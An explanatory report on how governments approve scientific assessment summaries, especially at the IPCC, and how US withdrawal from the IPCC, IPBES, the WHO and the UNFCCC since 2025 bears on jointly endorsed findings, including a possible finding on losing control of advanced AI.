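# The US withdrawal from multilateral scientific assessment since 2025 and its effect on jointly endorsed AI findings

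## How governments come to endorse a scientific finding

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts review existing research for governments. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988 and which now has 195 member countries. More recent assessments cover artificial intelligence (AI). Some assessments carry unusual weight because governments have agreed on the wording of the summary, so a government that later disputes a sentence is disputing wording its own delegates accepted. Since January 2025, the United States has left or stopped attending several bodies that produce such reports. It has also declined to back the second International AI Safety Report and voted against the new UN scientific panel on AI.

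How much those decisions matter depends on what a government does when it endorses a finding. A jointly endorsed finding is a statement about the evidence that two or more governments have accepted in the same words. For a sentence about warming in an IPCC summary, the meeting minutes record fairly exactly which governments accepted it and how. No government has approved, as part of an assessment, a sentence saying that people could lose control of advanced AI, meaning that they could no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Such a sentence is therefore not yet a jointly endorsed finding.

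### From outline to approved summary

The IPCC's procedures for preparing reports define three levels of government endorsement (IPCC, 2013). "Approval" means that governments have discussed and agreed the text line by line, and "adoption" means that they have endorsed it section by section. "Acceptance", the least demanding level, means that they have not discussed the text line by line but regard it as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject. Governments approve only the summary for policymakers, the short part of an assessment whose text they negotiate with the authors. They accept the underlying chapters, which can run to more than 1,000 pages and whose covers must carry a notice that the report is "not approved in detail".

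Governments are involved from the start. They help to nominate the experts for a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline. The plenary, the meeting of member governments, then decides whether to produce a report and sets its scope, schedule and budget. According to Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, governments in the IPCC had still not agreed by April 2026, after five consecutive sessions, when its next main reports are due. Governments also nominate authors, but the bureau of each working group, a committee of climate experts elected by the governments, selects them. The bureau is supposed to look for a range of scientific views and a spread of regions.

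The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then review a second draft, together with a draft summary, for at least another eight weeks, and each government returns one combined set of comments. Governments can then submit a final round of written comments on the summary alone. For the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, the authors considered about 42,000 comments across all the drafts, and governments sent more than 3,600 on the last draft of the summary, according to *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks.

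The approval session comes next. It usually takes about five days and often runs through the last night. Hughes (2024) describes the process in *The Politics of Approval*, drawing on interviews and her own observation. Staff project the summary onto a screen. The scientists who wrote the passage under discussion join the chairs on the podium, explain the evidence for it and listen to the changes that governments want. Delegates may propose any wording, but the scientists judge whether it still fits the underlying chapter. When governments are far apart, the chair asks them to work on the sentence with the scientists in a smaller group, which then brings the result back to the full session.

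Most of the changes are modest. In 2018 Saudi Arabia, with support from Brazil, Egypt and India, wanted the passage on observed warming to present the warming as the result of a long-term trend. After informal talks, delegates agreed to open the sentence with the words "reflecting the long-term warming trend since pre-industrial times". A Saudi request to add carbon dioxide "utilization" to a definition failed.

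Governments sometimes delete text entirely. During the approval of the 2014 report on cutting emissions, they spent three days in a contact group on material that sorted countries by income and emissions. When they could not agree, they deleted four figures and all the relevant paragraphs. The authors published the figures in the journal *Science* instead. A finding's presence in an approved summary is therefore good evidence that the governments present could accept it, but readers can infer little about the science from a finding's absence.

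Once a working group has approved a summary, the full plenary has to accept it before it counts as an official IPCC view. The plenary can note disagreements but can no longer change the wording, because every government was free to attend the approval. IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, works in much the same way. Its plenary approves the summary line by line but only accepts the chapters.

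### Consensus, dissent and absence

Governments approve a summary by consensus, which in practice means that a sentence passes when no delegation maintains an objection. The *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, which the IPCC last amended in 2013, require governments to use their best endeavours to reach consensus. If they cannot reach consensus on approving a report, the differing views "shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Scientific disagreements go into the document itself, where appropriate, and disagreements about policy or procedure go into the report of the meeting.

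Delegations dislike being the only one named in a footnote as objecting. Hughes recounts that Saudi Arabia dropped its objection to a sentence at a 1995 session in Madrid when it faced this prospect. A participant in negotiations over a 2018 summary told NDTV that the Saudi delegation stopped blocking a passage on reducing fossil fuel use just before its objection was to go into a footnote, and called the dispute "a game of chicken". The threat of a footnote did not settle whether the same summary should mention the Paris Agreement. The chairs invoked the rule on lack of consensus, and Saudi Arabia and Egypt entered reservations in the meeting report.

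Governments now disagree about how far this rule applies. In March, the IPCC (2026) collected proposals for revising its rules. India argued that without consensus there can be no approval and no report, while the United Kingdom wanted formal voting on procedural questions. India's reading is hard to reconcile with the Principles, which provide for recording dissent when there is no consensus, or with what the chairs did in 2018. It may still prevail in practice, because the plenary would need consensus to settle the question and has postponed the whole review to later sessions.

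An absent government cannot hold up a sentence during the session or bargain over a footnote, and the Principles set no minimum attendance for approving a report. (Saudi Arabia asked in March for a rule that a majority of developing countries be present for every decision.) The summary is still published as a report of the whole IPCC. The absent government's silence counts as neither objection nor agreement. Consensus means only that nobody present objected, so a government that stayed away can later say, correctly, that it took no part. A delegation that misses only a small group, however, can reopen the text when it returns to the full session. Saudi negotiators have used this to gain time.

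Governments are also often absent. Hughes counted an average of 111 governments at the sessions that approved the final synthesis report of each cycle, and only 42 countries attended all the sessions she examined. Roughly 30 take an active part. Attendance is no higher at ordinary business meetings. *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025) reported 89 member countries in Lima in October 2025, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) reported 106 in Bangkok. Some members with limited resources skipped the Bangkok meeting because the main dispute was not on the agenda.

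Nobody infers much from an absence of that kind, but a US absence is harder to overlook. In the cycle that ended in 2023, the United States made about 9% of the interventions that Hughes tallied in the three working group approvals. It also supplied 14% of the authors who drafted the summaries in that cycle and the one before.

### Degrees of endorsement

Line-by-line approval is one of the ways a government can associate itself with a finding. The table lists these ways from weakest to strongest, according to how closely each ties a government to specific wording.

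| Act | What the government does | What it commits the government to |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in a personal capacity | At most, helps to choose the people | Nothing in the text; the experts answer for it |
| Named backing | Nominates an expert, or lets its name stand on the report | Support for the exercise, but for no particular sentence |
| Resolution | Votes or agrees to "welcome" or "note" a finished report | A public attitude to the report as a whole; "note" concedes little beyond its existence |
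| Line-by-line approval | Negotiates the summary with the authors and lets each sentence pass | The sentences as a fair summary of the evidence, with no duty to act on them |
| Leaders' joint statement | Issues the words as its own | A political position that others can hold it to, though rarely a legal duty |

Today's two main AI assessments belong in the first two rows. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel) has 40 experts, appointed by the General Assembly in February 2026, who serve in a personal capacity. The International AI Safety Report, an expert report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the named backing of the governments that nominated its expert advisers. Governments do not approve the text of either assessment, so a warning about loss of control in either one represents its authors' view, and even the countries that back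 the Safety Report have not agreed to its wording.

Approval would also be hard to fit into the UN AI panel's timetable, because the panel has to report every year. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI, noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and an IPBES assessment about three.

Despite the order in the table, a government may approve a summary and then refuse a step that looks smaller. Approving a summary and accepting it politically are separate acts, as the 2018 dispute over the IPCC's 1.5°C report showed. That October, the United States let the summary through but stated that its approval did not imply endorsement of all the key messages. Two months later, at UN climate talks in Katowice, it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" the report and offering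 to "note" it instead. Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science* quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that to welcome the report "would denote endorsement". The meeting ended that night without agreement on either verb.

The United States argued in October 2018 that governments had never negotiated the underlying report, so approving the summary could not amount to endorsing its key findings, according to *New IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C adopted* (Bose, 2018). For the chapters, this argument matches the IPCC's own definition of acceptance. It is weaker for the summary, because delegates had gone through every line and the Americans had been among the more vocal. Even so, approval signifies only that the summary is consistent with the factual material in the full report, not that a government believes it or will act on it.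 But a government that has approved the summary can no longer easily claim that it misstates the evidence.

A joint statement by leaders leaves a government less room to distance itself from the wording, because the government makes the statement itself. It also makes refusal more visible. At the 2018 G20 summit in Argentina, for example, the United States was the only member that declined to endorse the Paris Agreement. The closest example on AI so far is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that advanced AI could bring unintended problems of control. Governments accepted that warning as diplomatic language at a summit, before the first International AI Safety Report existed, and the declaration does not bind them to the findings of any later assessment.

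## How the United States left international scientific bodies after January 2025

When the United States disliked findings in the IPCC's 1.5°C report in 2018, it bargained over the wording and then distanced itself from the result. Since January 2025, it has more often left the body concerned or stopped going to its meetings. President Donald Trump first ordered the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, then had his secretary of state review every international organisation and treaty it belonged to. In January 2026, he published a list of 66 bodies to leave, including the IPCC.

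### The Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump told the US ambassador to the UN to give immediate notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 accord on limiting global warming. His reasons were mainly economic. In his order, *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (2025), he objected to agreements that send taxpayers' money to countries that do not need or deserve it, and insisted that no such agreement should unfairly burden the United States.

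Trump declared that the United States would consider itself out of the Paris Agreement as soon as it had given notice, but the agreement requires a year's wait. The United Nations received the notice on 27 January 2025, and its formal notification, *United States of America* (2025), gives 27 January 2026 as the date the withdrawal takes effect. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, treats the withdrawal as immediate in *We're out of the Paris Agreement—again!* and expects it to last four years. Under the treaty's terms, the United States remained a party for the first of those years, although according to Keating it failed to report its national emissions in 2025 and sent no delegation to that year's UN climate summit.

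The United States is the only country to have left the Paris Agreement twice, as Schonhardt (2026) notes in *So long, Paris*. A country cannot give notice of withdrawal during its first three years in the agreement, so the first Trump administration had to wait until November 2019. The first exit took effect a year later, the day after the presidential election that Joe Biden won, and Biden rejoined on his first day in office. By 2025 the three-year bar had expired, so Trump could give notice at once.

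Trump also signed an order on his first day to leave the World Health Organization (WHO). A year later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the exit was complete. *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health and Human Services Kennedy* blamed the WHO for failures during the COVID-19 pandemic and accused it of pursuing a politicised agenda. According to the statement, the WHO maintained that it had not approved the withdrawal and that the United States owed it compensation, and was refusing to hand over the American flag that had hung outside.

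### The review and the list of 66 bodies

On 4 February 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14199, which the Federal Register published as *Withdrawing the United States From and Ending Funding to Certain United Nations Organizations* (2025). The order gave Secretary of State Marco Rubio 180 days to review all US treaties and every intergovernmental organisation that the United States belonged to and supported, and to determine which were contrary to US interests and whether those could be reformed. It also ended US participation in the UN Human Rights Council and set a separate 90-day review of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Later that year, the administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO too.

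Trump announced the outcome of the general review in a memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). He wrote that he had considered Rubio's report and concluded that belonging to, taking part in or supporting 66 bodies was contrary to US interests. He did not address reform again or give reasons for individual choices.

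The memorandum lists 35 non-UN organisations and 31 UN organisations. For UN entities, Trump defined withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities to the extent permitted by law". A stricter definition would have been hard to apply because some of the entries, such as the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are offices of the UN itself, and a country cannot resign from them while it remains in the UN. According to the research institute IISD, Secretary-General António Guterres responded that every member is legally obliged to contribute to the regular and peacekeeping budgets.

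The IPCC is on the non-UN list, along with IPBES. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which governments concluded the Paris Agreement, is on the UN list. Calling the IPCC a non-UN organisation is odd, since two UN agencies, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), founded it and the General Assembly endorsed their decision. Neither founder is on either list. Because the IPCC is listed as a non-UN organisation, the definition of withdrawal, strictly read, does not cover it. This makes little practical difference, because Trump rejected membership, participation and support for all 66 bodies.

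Rubio gave the official reasons the same day in a press statement, *Withdrawal from Wasteful, Ineffective, or Harmful International Organizations* (Rubio, 2026). He described the bodies as redundant, badly run, captured by interests opposed to those of the United States, or a threat to its sovereignty. He cited "climate orthodoxy", diversity mandates and gender-equity campaigns as evidence that many international organisations now served a "globalist project". He also wrote that the United States would stop giving "the legitimizing weight of our participation" to institutions that were irrelevant to its interests or conflicted with them.

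Legitimacy is the most relevant of these reasons to scientific assessment, and Rubio evidently saw US participation as valuable and worth withholding. It is hard to tell from the other reasons why the administration chose the IPCC, because Rubio applied them collectively to a list that also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee and a forum of European highway laboratories. Neither he nor Trump disputed a specific finding of the IPCC or IPBES in these documents.

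Some supporters of leaving the UNFCCC doubted that climate negotiations work. George David Banks, international climate adviser in Trump's first term, called the convention "a joke", and Eos reports the view that leaving it could open other ways to cooperate on climate change. This criticism does not apply to the IPCC, which assesses research and does not negotiate emission cuts.

Trump wrote in January that he was still considering further findings from the review, and the exits have continued. In late September 2026, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which it had joined in 2000, according to *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

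### Leaving a treaty and leaving a panel

The memorandum could not by itself take the United States out of the UNFCCC. Under Article 25 of the convention, a country has to notify the UN secretary-general in writing, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after he receives the notice. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026, seven weeks after the memorandum. Its withdrawal will take effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Until then, the country remains a party and keeps all the duties of a party, including reporting its emissions. No other country has announced that it would leave the convention.

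Most of the practical consequences came before the withdrawal took legal effect. The United States typically contributes about 22% of the core budget of the convention's secretariat, and the administration had already stopped paying. Paul Watkinson, a former French climate negotiator, told Keating that the United States had in some ways already suspended its participation, so a formal exit would not change its behaviour much. Even after February 2027, it could attend the talks as an observer.

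Leaving the IPCC requires no notice or waiting period. In a statement the day after the memorandum, the IPCC said that participation is voluntary and open to all UN and WMO members, "with or without a formal announcement". In effect, a government leaves when it stops attending plenaries, nominating authors and paying. The United States had done none of these since early 2025, when it missed a plenary for the first time since the panel's founding. In the same statement, the IPCC still gave its membership as 195 states. The memorandum mainly turned the US absence, which the government could have ended quietly, into a declared policy.

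IPBES has 153 member governments. After the memorandum, its chair, David Obura, said the United States had sent no formal notification of withdrawal, as Dialogue Earth reported in *Trump abandons international climate, biodiversity and energy bodies*. IPBES still expected the announcement to lead to the end of US membership, according to Media India. When the plenary met in February, Obura told delegates only that the United States had announced its intention to withdraw.

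### How a later president could return

A new administration could return to the IPCC simply by sending a delegation to the next plenary, because Trump has not ordered withdrawal from the UN or the WMO. But it could not reopen summaries that other governments had approved in the meantime.

Leaving the UNFCCC is legally more complicated because the Senate approved it in 1992, by 92 votes to 0. The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty but does not specify how to leave one. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to settle a similar dispute, *Goldwater v. Carter*, on the ground that it was a political question. Sue Biniaz, a former US climate envoy and one of the main legal architects of the Paris Agreement, told Keating that presidents have in practice withdrawn from treaties without Senate approval and that the mainstream legal view allows it. Congress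 could pass a law against withdrawal, as it did for NATO in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, but she thinks that is politically unlikely.

Lawyers disagree more sharply about how the United States could rejoin. Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the Senate's 1992 consent to the convention is still in effect. If so, a president could rejoin without another Senate vote, and the convention would apply again 90 days after the president deposited the required document with the UN. Biniaz finds this persuasive. Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School also sees a strong case for this view and cites two precedents. The Carter administration rejoined the International Labour Organization in 1980 without asking Congress, after the Ford administration had withdrawn. The United States has also left and rejoined UNESCO twice, and is now leaving for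 a third time.

Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, however, thinks rejoining would need a new Senate vote, and therefore sees "no way back now" into the climate treaties. Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School notes that nobody has tested Galbraith's theory in court. Hathaway's precedents are helpful but not decisive, because a court might treat membership of an organisation differently from a climate treaty that the Senate approved by a formal vote. The courts might also avoid the question, as the Supreme Court did in 1979. If they did, a president who rejoined without a new Senate vote would probably succeed.

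Only parties to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) can join the Paris Agreement. Biden needed 30 days to rejoin the agreement in 2021 because the United States had never left the UNFCCC. A president taking office in January 2029 would first have to wait 90 days to re-enter the convention, even if re-entry needed no Senate vote. Rejoining Paris would also need no Senate vote if, as Barack Obama held, the agreement imposes no binding legal obligations on the United States. The Competitive Enterprise Institute rejects this view and argues that Obama and Biden only "purported to join".

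Members of Congress have already begun discussing a return. At the UN climate summit in Türkiye in November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called Democratic gains in the midterm elections a chance to start rejoining the Paris Agreement. But she predicted that the United States would need a Democratic administration in 2029 to resume a broader leading role, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

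### US conduct in other assessments

Trump's first administration also had little sympathy for climate science diplomacy. It cut US contributions to the IPCC in 2017, and other countries increased theirs in response. But it still sent delegations to the plenaries, including the 2018 session on the 1.5°C report. Since 2025, US conduct has ranged from full withdrawal to ordinary participation.

| Body or assessment | Outcome | What the United States did | What followed |
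|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Absent, then left | Missed plenaries from early 2025; announced its exit in January 2026 | Other governments continued the work |
| IPBES | Left | Announced its exit in January 2026 | Governments approved a new summary in February 2026 |
| WHO | Left | Ordered its exit in January 2025 and declared it complete a year later | The WHO disputed the exit |
| Global Environment Outlook | Attended and objected | Spoke only at the end of the approval meeting in October 2025 | UNEP published the report without an approved summary |
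| Chemicals and waste panel | Still taking part | Attended and spoke at the first plenary in February 2026 | Governments could not agree on rules of procedure |
| Ozone assessment | Still taking part, at least formally | Left the ozone treaties off its exit list | US treaty obligations continue |

The ozone entry has the weakest evidence. UNEP and the WMO organise the assessment to support the treaties that protect the ozone layer, and the memorandum lists neither those treaties nor the two agencies. This shows only that Trump has not ordered an exit, not that the government still funds or contributes to the science.

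The Global Environment Outlook is UNEP's broad survey of the state of the environment. Since 1997, each edition had come with a summary that governments negotiated line by line. In late October 2025, governments met in Nairobi for five days to approve the summary of the seventh edition, and for the first time they failed. According to minutes seen by AFP (Taipei Times, 2025), the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries disagreed with passages on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. UNEP published the full report of more than 1,200 pages in December anyway.

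Accounts of the US role differ. UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, said that the United States had been "quite quiet" and had spoken only at the end. Robert Watson, a co-chair of the report and a former chair of the IPCC, told BBC News, in remarks republished by the Nigerian broadcaster Kapital FM, that the Americans had decided not to attend, then joined by teleconference at the end to reject most of the report. Either way, the United States took little or no part in the bargaining and then opposed the result. Saudi objections and many other disputes also contributed to the failure.

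The disagreement continued at the December meeting of the UN Environment Assembly, UNEP's governing body. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) records that delegates could not agree on how to reflect the report in their decisions. They left the report out of UNEP's strategy for 2026–2029, although ministers welcomed its launch in a separate declaration. The New Indian Express, describing UN environment talks around the time of the launch, reports that a US representative spoke of "stepping back" from parts of the process and accused UNEP of exceeding its mandate. UNEP's published list of the report's funders includes China but not the United States.

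IPBES, by contrast, finished its work without US support. At a plenary in Manchester in February 2026, governments approved the summary of a new assessment of business and biodiversity, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026). Delegates argued over human rights, harmful subsidies and genetic data, and several sessions ran into the evening. Many expressed disappointment at the US decision to leave, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo raised its financial consequences. But six countries, including Poland and Rwanda, had joined IPBES by the end of the meeting.

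A government can block a text even if it turns up at the last minute, but not if it has left. The two cases only partly support that conclusion, because the Global Environment Outlook called for an end to fossil fuel use, while the IPBES report dealt mainly with companies. Saudi Arabia might have blocked the Outlook's summary on its own. Still, a US delegation that comes only to object may make an approved finding less likely than if no delegation came.

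That same week, by contrast, the United States took part in the first plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution in Geneva. Governments had founded the panel in June 2025 to do for pollution what the IPCC does for climate. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026), the US delegation agreed with China that electing uncontested members of the panel's bureau by acclamation would let the bureau start work. At the end of the meeting, it backed the chair's plan to resume the session later.

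The meeting's session never formally opened, because Russia feared losing a contested vote for a seat on the bureau and governments could not agree on the panel's rules of procedure. US participation therefore suggests that the country is willing to help set up a new scientific panel, but does not yet show that it would approve the panel's findings. One observer thought even 2030 would be a very ambitious date for the panel's first assessments.

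### What separates the bodies it left from those it kept

Subject matter partly explains which bodies the United States left. By Keating's count, 18 of the 66 bodies work on climate change, biodiversity or clean energy, and Rubio complained about climate orthodoxy. But the United States has stayed in UNEP and the WMO, which both work on climate change, and has left many bodies that do not.

The official argument about sovereignty explains these choices less well. The United States left the IPCC, which cannot require anything of a government, but stayed in the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping and was considering a charge on ships' emissions in 2025. The United States threatened countries that supported the charge with tariffs and visa restrictions, and the organisation postponed its decision. The administration appears more willing to stay in bodies where other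 governments might adopt rules affecting American businesses and where it can influence or stop those rules. The chemicals panel may be a milder example, since its members are still writing its procedures.

Influence also cannot fully explain the administration's choices. The IPCC decides by consensus, so a US delegation could have held up a summary there, as it did at UNEP, but the administration chose to stay away. The most plausible reading is that it leaves a body when it dislikes the body's message and sees no immediate disadvantage in losing its seat. This is an inference from a few cases, and it cannot be checked against the administration's own reasons because the administration has not published them for each body.

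The list includes no body devoted to AI, though it includes two concerned with digital policy, the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. The United States could not have left the UN AI panel in the same way, because the panel has no member governments. The United States instead registered its opposition with a vote in the General Assembly.

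## What happened to the IPCC without the United States

The IPCC is the best available test of how a consensus body copes without the United States. Before 2025, it had never held a plenary without a US delegation, and the United States was its largest government donor. Almost two years later, the panel is still working and American scientists are still writing for it, but it is short of money and its members cannot agree when to publish their next main reports. That disagreement began while the United States was still attending, so the US absence cannot have started it.

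### How the United States stopped taking part

The United States missed an IPCC plenary for the first time in early 2025, when the panel met in Hangzhou, China. Shortly before the session opened, reports emerged that the US government had refused its officials permission to attend. The IPCC dates the session to February, while Keating dates it to March. Both are partly right, because the talks overran by more than a day and ended late on Saturday 1 March, according to an AFP report on TerraDaily.

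NASA also ended its contract for the technical support unit of Working Group III, which assesses ways to cut emissions. Each of the IPCC's three working groups has such a unit for scientific and operational help, usually shared between the home countries of its two co-chairs. At the same time, NASA abolished the post of chief scientist, held by Kate Calvin, a co-chair of Working Group III.

Americans hold senior posts at the IPCC, although their government has declared that it is leaving. Calvin kept her position at the panel, whose member governments elect the co-chairs for a whole assessment cycle. In Bangkok in March 2026, she answered delegates' questions about her group's work, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that another American, Ko Barrett, was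 serving as interim secretary by October.

### Money

The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, and the United States gave nothing in 2025. Keating calculates that the United States has provided about $67 million over the panel's history. That is around 30% of all voluntary contributions and more than four times as much as the European Union, the next-largest direct contributor, has given.

At the Lima plenary that October, the secretariat reported a shortfall of 1.7 million Swiss francs for the year, according to Templeton and colleagues. US contributions averaged about $1.8 million a year from 1988 to 2024, so the missing American money is roughly the size of the gap. The comparison is crude because US payments varied widely from year to year.

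Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) links the pressure on the budget directly to the US withdrawal. But Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, told delegates in Bangkok that spending had exceeded contributions for the past few years, which suggests that the imbalance predates the US exit. On current trends, the IPCC's fund will run out by 2028, when governments are supposed to approve the main reports.

Other countries made up for the US cut in 2017, but this time they have not yet given enough to stop the panel's fund from shrinking. Many help in kind by hosting meetings or support units. In Lima, ten governments, including China, India and France, reminded the secretariat that it had left such help off its list for 2025. In-kind help saves the panel money, but it does not refill the fund, which pays for scientists and officials from developing countries to take part.

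A more immediate cause of the "serious funding crisis" that Keating reported after the October 2026 plenary in Addis Ababa was governments' failure to approve a budget. They failed because the budget depends on the timetable for the reports. In Lima, Saudi Arabia had already objected to taking note of the budget forecasts for later years, arguing that they would prejudge the timetable. Even with a full US contribution, the panel could have reached the end of 2026 without an agreed budget for 2027.

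### Authors

The US government nominated no authors for the IPCC's seventh and current cycle of reports. American scientists are still taking part, because governments are not the only bodies that can nominate authors. Keating counted 55 authors with US affiliations across the three working group reports but gave no total, so the American share of all authors cannot be calculated from this count. The count also cannot be compared directly with the 14% of summary authors that the United States supplied in the previous two cycles, because only some authors draft the summaries.

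Universities and charities have taken over much of the US government's supporting role. IPCC authors are unpaid, and their governments normally cover their travel. The IPCC pays for scientists from developing countries. In 2025 a group of American universities and research institutions formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, which has been raising money for US authors' travel. Chris Field, a former co-chair of Working Group II, told Keating that several philanthropies were also helping US authors.

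This arrangement preserves US expertise better than US influence. Gabi Hegerl of the University of Edinburgh, who has worked on several IPCC reports, thinks US scientists' contribution and influence are reduced for now, despite their enthusiasm. An alliance of universities can pay for authors' travel, but it cannot commit the United States to a finding. It also depends on donors continuing to fund it until the cycle ends in 2029.

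The missing timetable has made planning harder for authors from every country. After the Hangzhou meeting, Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* quoted an IPCC scientist who said it would be hard to accept a nomination without knowing when the work would fall. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that scientists working on the IPCC reports issued an open letter about funding and dates in November 2026.

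### The text

As things stand, the US government will have no say in the wording of the next reports. The effect on the text is still unknown, because governments have not approved any IPCC summary since the United States left. The first opportunity comes in Singapore on 15–19 March 2027, when they are due to consider a special report on climate change and cities.

Governments have still agreed on the content of reports without the United States. In Hangzhou they agreed the outlines of all three working group reports, so nominations of authors could begin. In Lima they settled the outline of a report on how to count carbon removal in national emissions inventories. Some delegations had doubted whether it should cover removing carbon dioxide directly from oceans and other waters, and governments compromised by agreeing to hold an expert meeting on the subject.

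Agreeing on an outline is much easier than agreeing on a finding, because an outline only determines what a report will discuss. The next arguments may be over passages like the annex about a workshop on climate tipping points, which Saudi Arabia, supported by India, asked the panel to delete in Bangkok. France and Belgium opposed the deletion. The United States might have contested such passages, and several other governments will do so in its absence.

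### Six plenaries without a timetable

The IPCC's three working groups report on climate science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, and a synthesis report then combines their work. Governments began the seventh cycle in July 2023 and agreed in January 2024 to publish the synthesis in 2029, but they have not agreed on dates for the three working group reports. In each of the six earlier cycles, they settled the timetable in less than two years, according to Keating. This time they have failed to agree at plenaries in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa.

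The IPCC's member governments disagree mainly about whether its three reports should be finished in time for the global stocktake, a review every five years of the world's collective progress under the Paris Agreement. The second stocktake ends in November 2028 at COP33, that year's UN climate summit, and will inform the next round of national climate targets. Some governments want all three reports finished by then, while others want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to follow in 2029.

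Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want the reports finished in 2028, according to Basu (2026) in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. The scientists in charge of the reports also advise finishing then. Governments routinely followed such advice in earlier cycles, according to Øvrebø (2026) in *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp*. The Netherlands said in Bangkok that reports delivered after the stocktake would be much less relevant to policy.

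India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya have argued most insistently for later dates. They say that officials and scientists in developing countries need more time to review drafts, especially when review periods overlap. Kenya's representative to the IPCC, Patricia Nying'uro, has argued that researchers there also need time to publish work that the reports can assess. Saudi Arabia and Russia add that the IPCC does not exist mainly to serve the stocktake.

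Supporters of the 2028 schedule dispute that it is rushed. Saint Kitts and Nevis pointed out that the seventh cycle includes fewer special reports than the sixth. Luxembourg noted that the pandemic had delayed the sixth cycle, which makes it a poor basis for comparison. The working group co-chairs said they had deliberately overlapped the reviews so that experts could see two drafts side by side.

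These arguments are hard to separate from the interests behind them. Kari de Pryck of the University of Geneva told Keating that there was clearly obstruction and that some countries benefit if the reports are late, though she also considered some of the concerns about inclusion legitimate. A government with few climate officials may struggle with three reviews in one year, and a large oil exporter may find that government's complaint useful.

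In Addis Ababa, governments did at least narrow down the choices. A contact group produced seven options and reduced them to four, which Bomzan lists:

| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Finished before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
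| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Option 3 matches a proposal based on submissions from Saudi Arabia and India, which Russia called ideal. Option 1 comes from the working group co-chairs, who had already offered it as a compromise in Lima. None of the four options would deliver all three reports before June 2028, when the stocktake's technical phase ends and governments turn to the political conclusions.

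IPCC chair Jim Skea suspended the meeting on Friday 16 October. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026) reports that the meeting had run over time and that many delegations from least developed countries and small island states had already had to leave. Most of these delegations wanted earlier reports. Their departure shows that long meetings can disadvantage governments with small travel budgets.

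The session resumed online in December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that early on 4 December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 and postponed talks on the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March. Skea welcomed the constructive tone, but Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, called the IPCC's announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading". He said work could continue, but under very difficult conditions.

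The delay probably favours the governments that want later reports. In April, Skea told Keating that publishing everything in 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026, because the competing schedules set different dates for authors' meetings and reviews during 2027. Governments have missed that deadline. They have not formally rejected the 2028 options, but each month of delay makes them harder to carry out.

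If the later reports come too late for the stocktake, governments will still have plenty of other science to cite, including UNEP's annual reports on emissions and adaptation and updates from the International Energy Agency. But governments do not approve these line by line, as they do the IPCC's summaries. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, told Keating that approved summaries in 2028 would put governments under "much higher pressure" to strengthen their message, but he doubted the summaries would change countries' basic interests.

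### China's position

China opposed the faster timetable before the United States left. China and other high-emitting developing countries, including India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and South Africa, resisted it at the Sofia plenary in mid-2024, according to Climate Home's *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk as countries clash* (2024).

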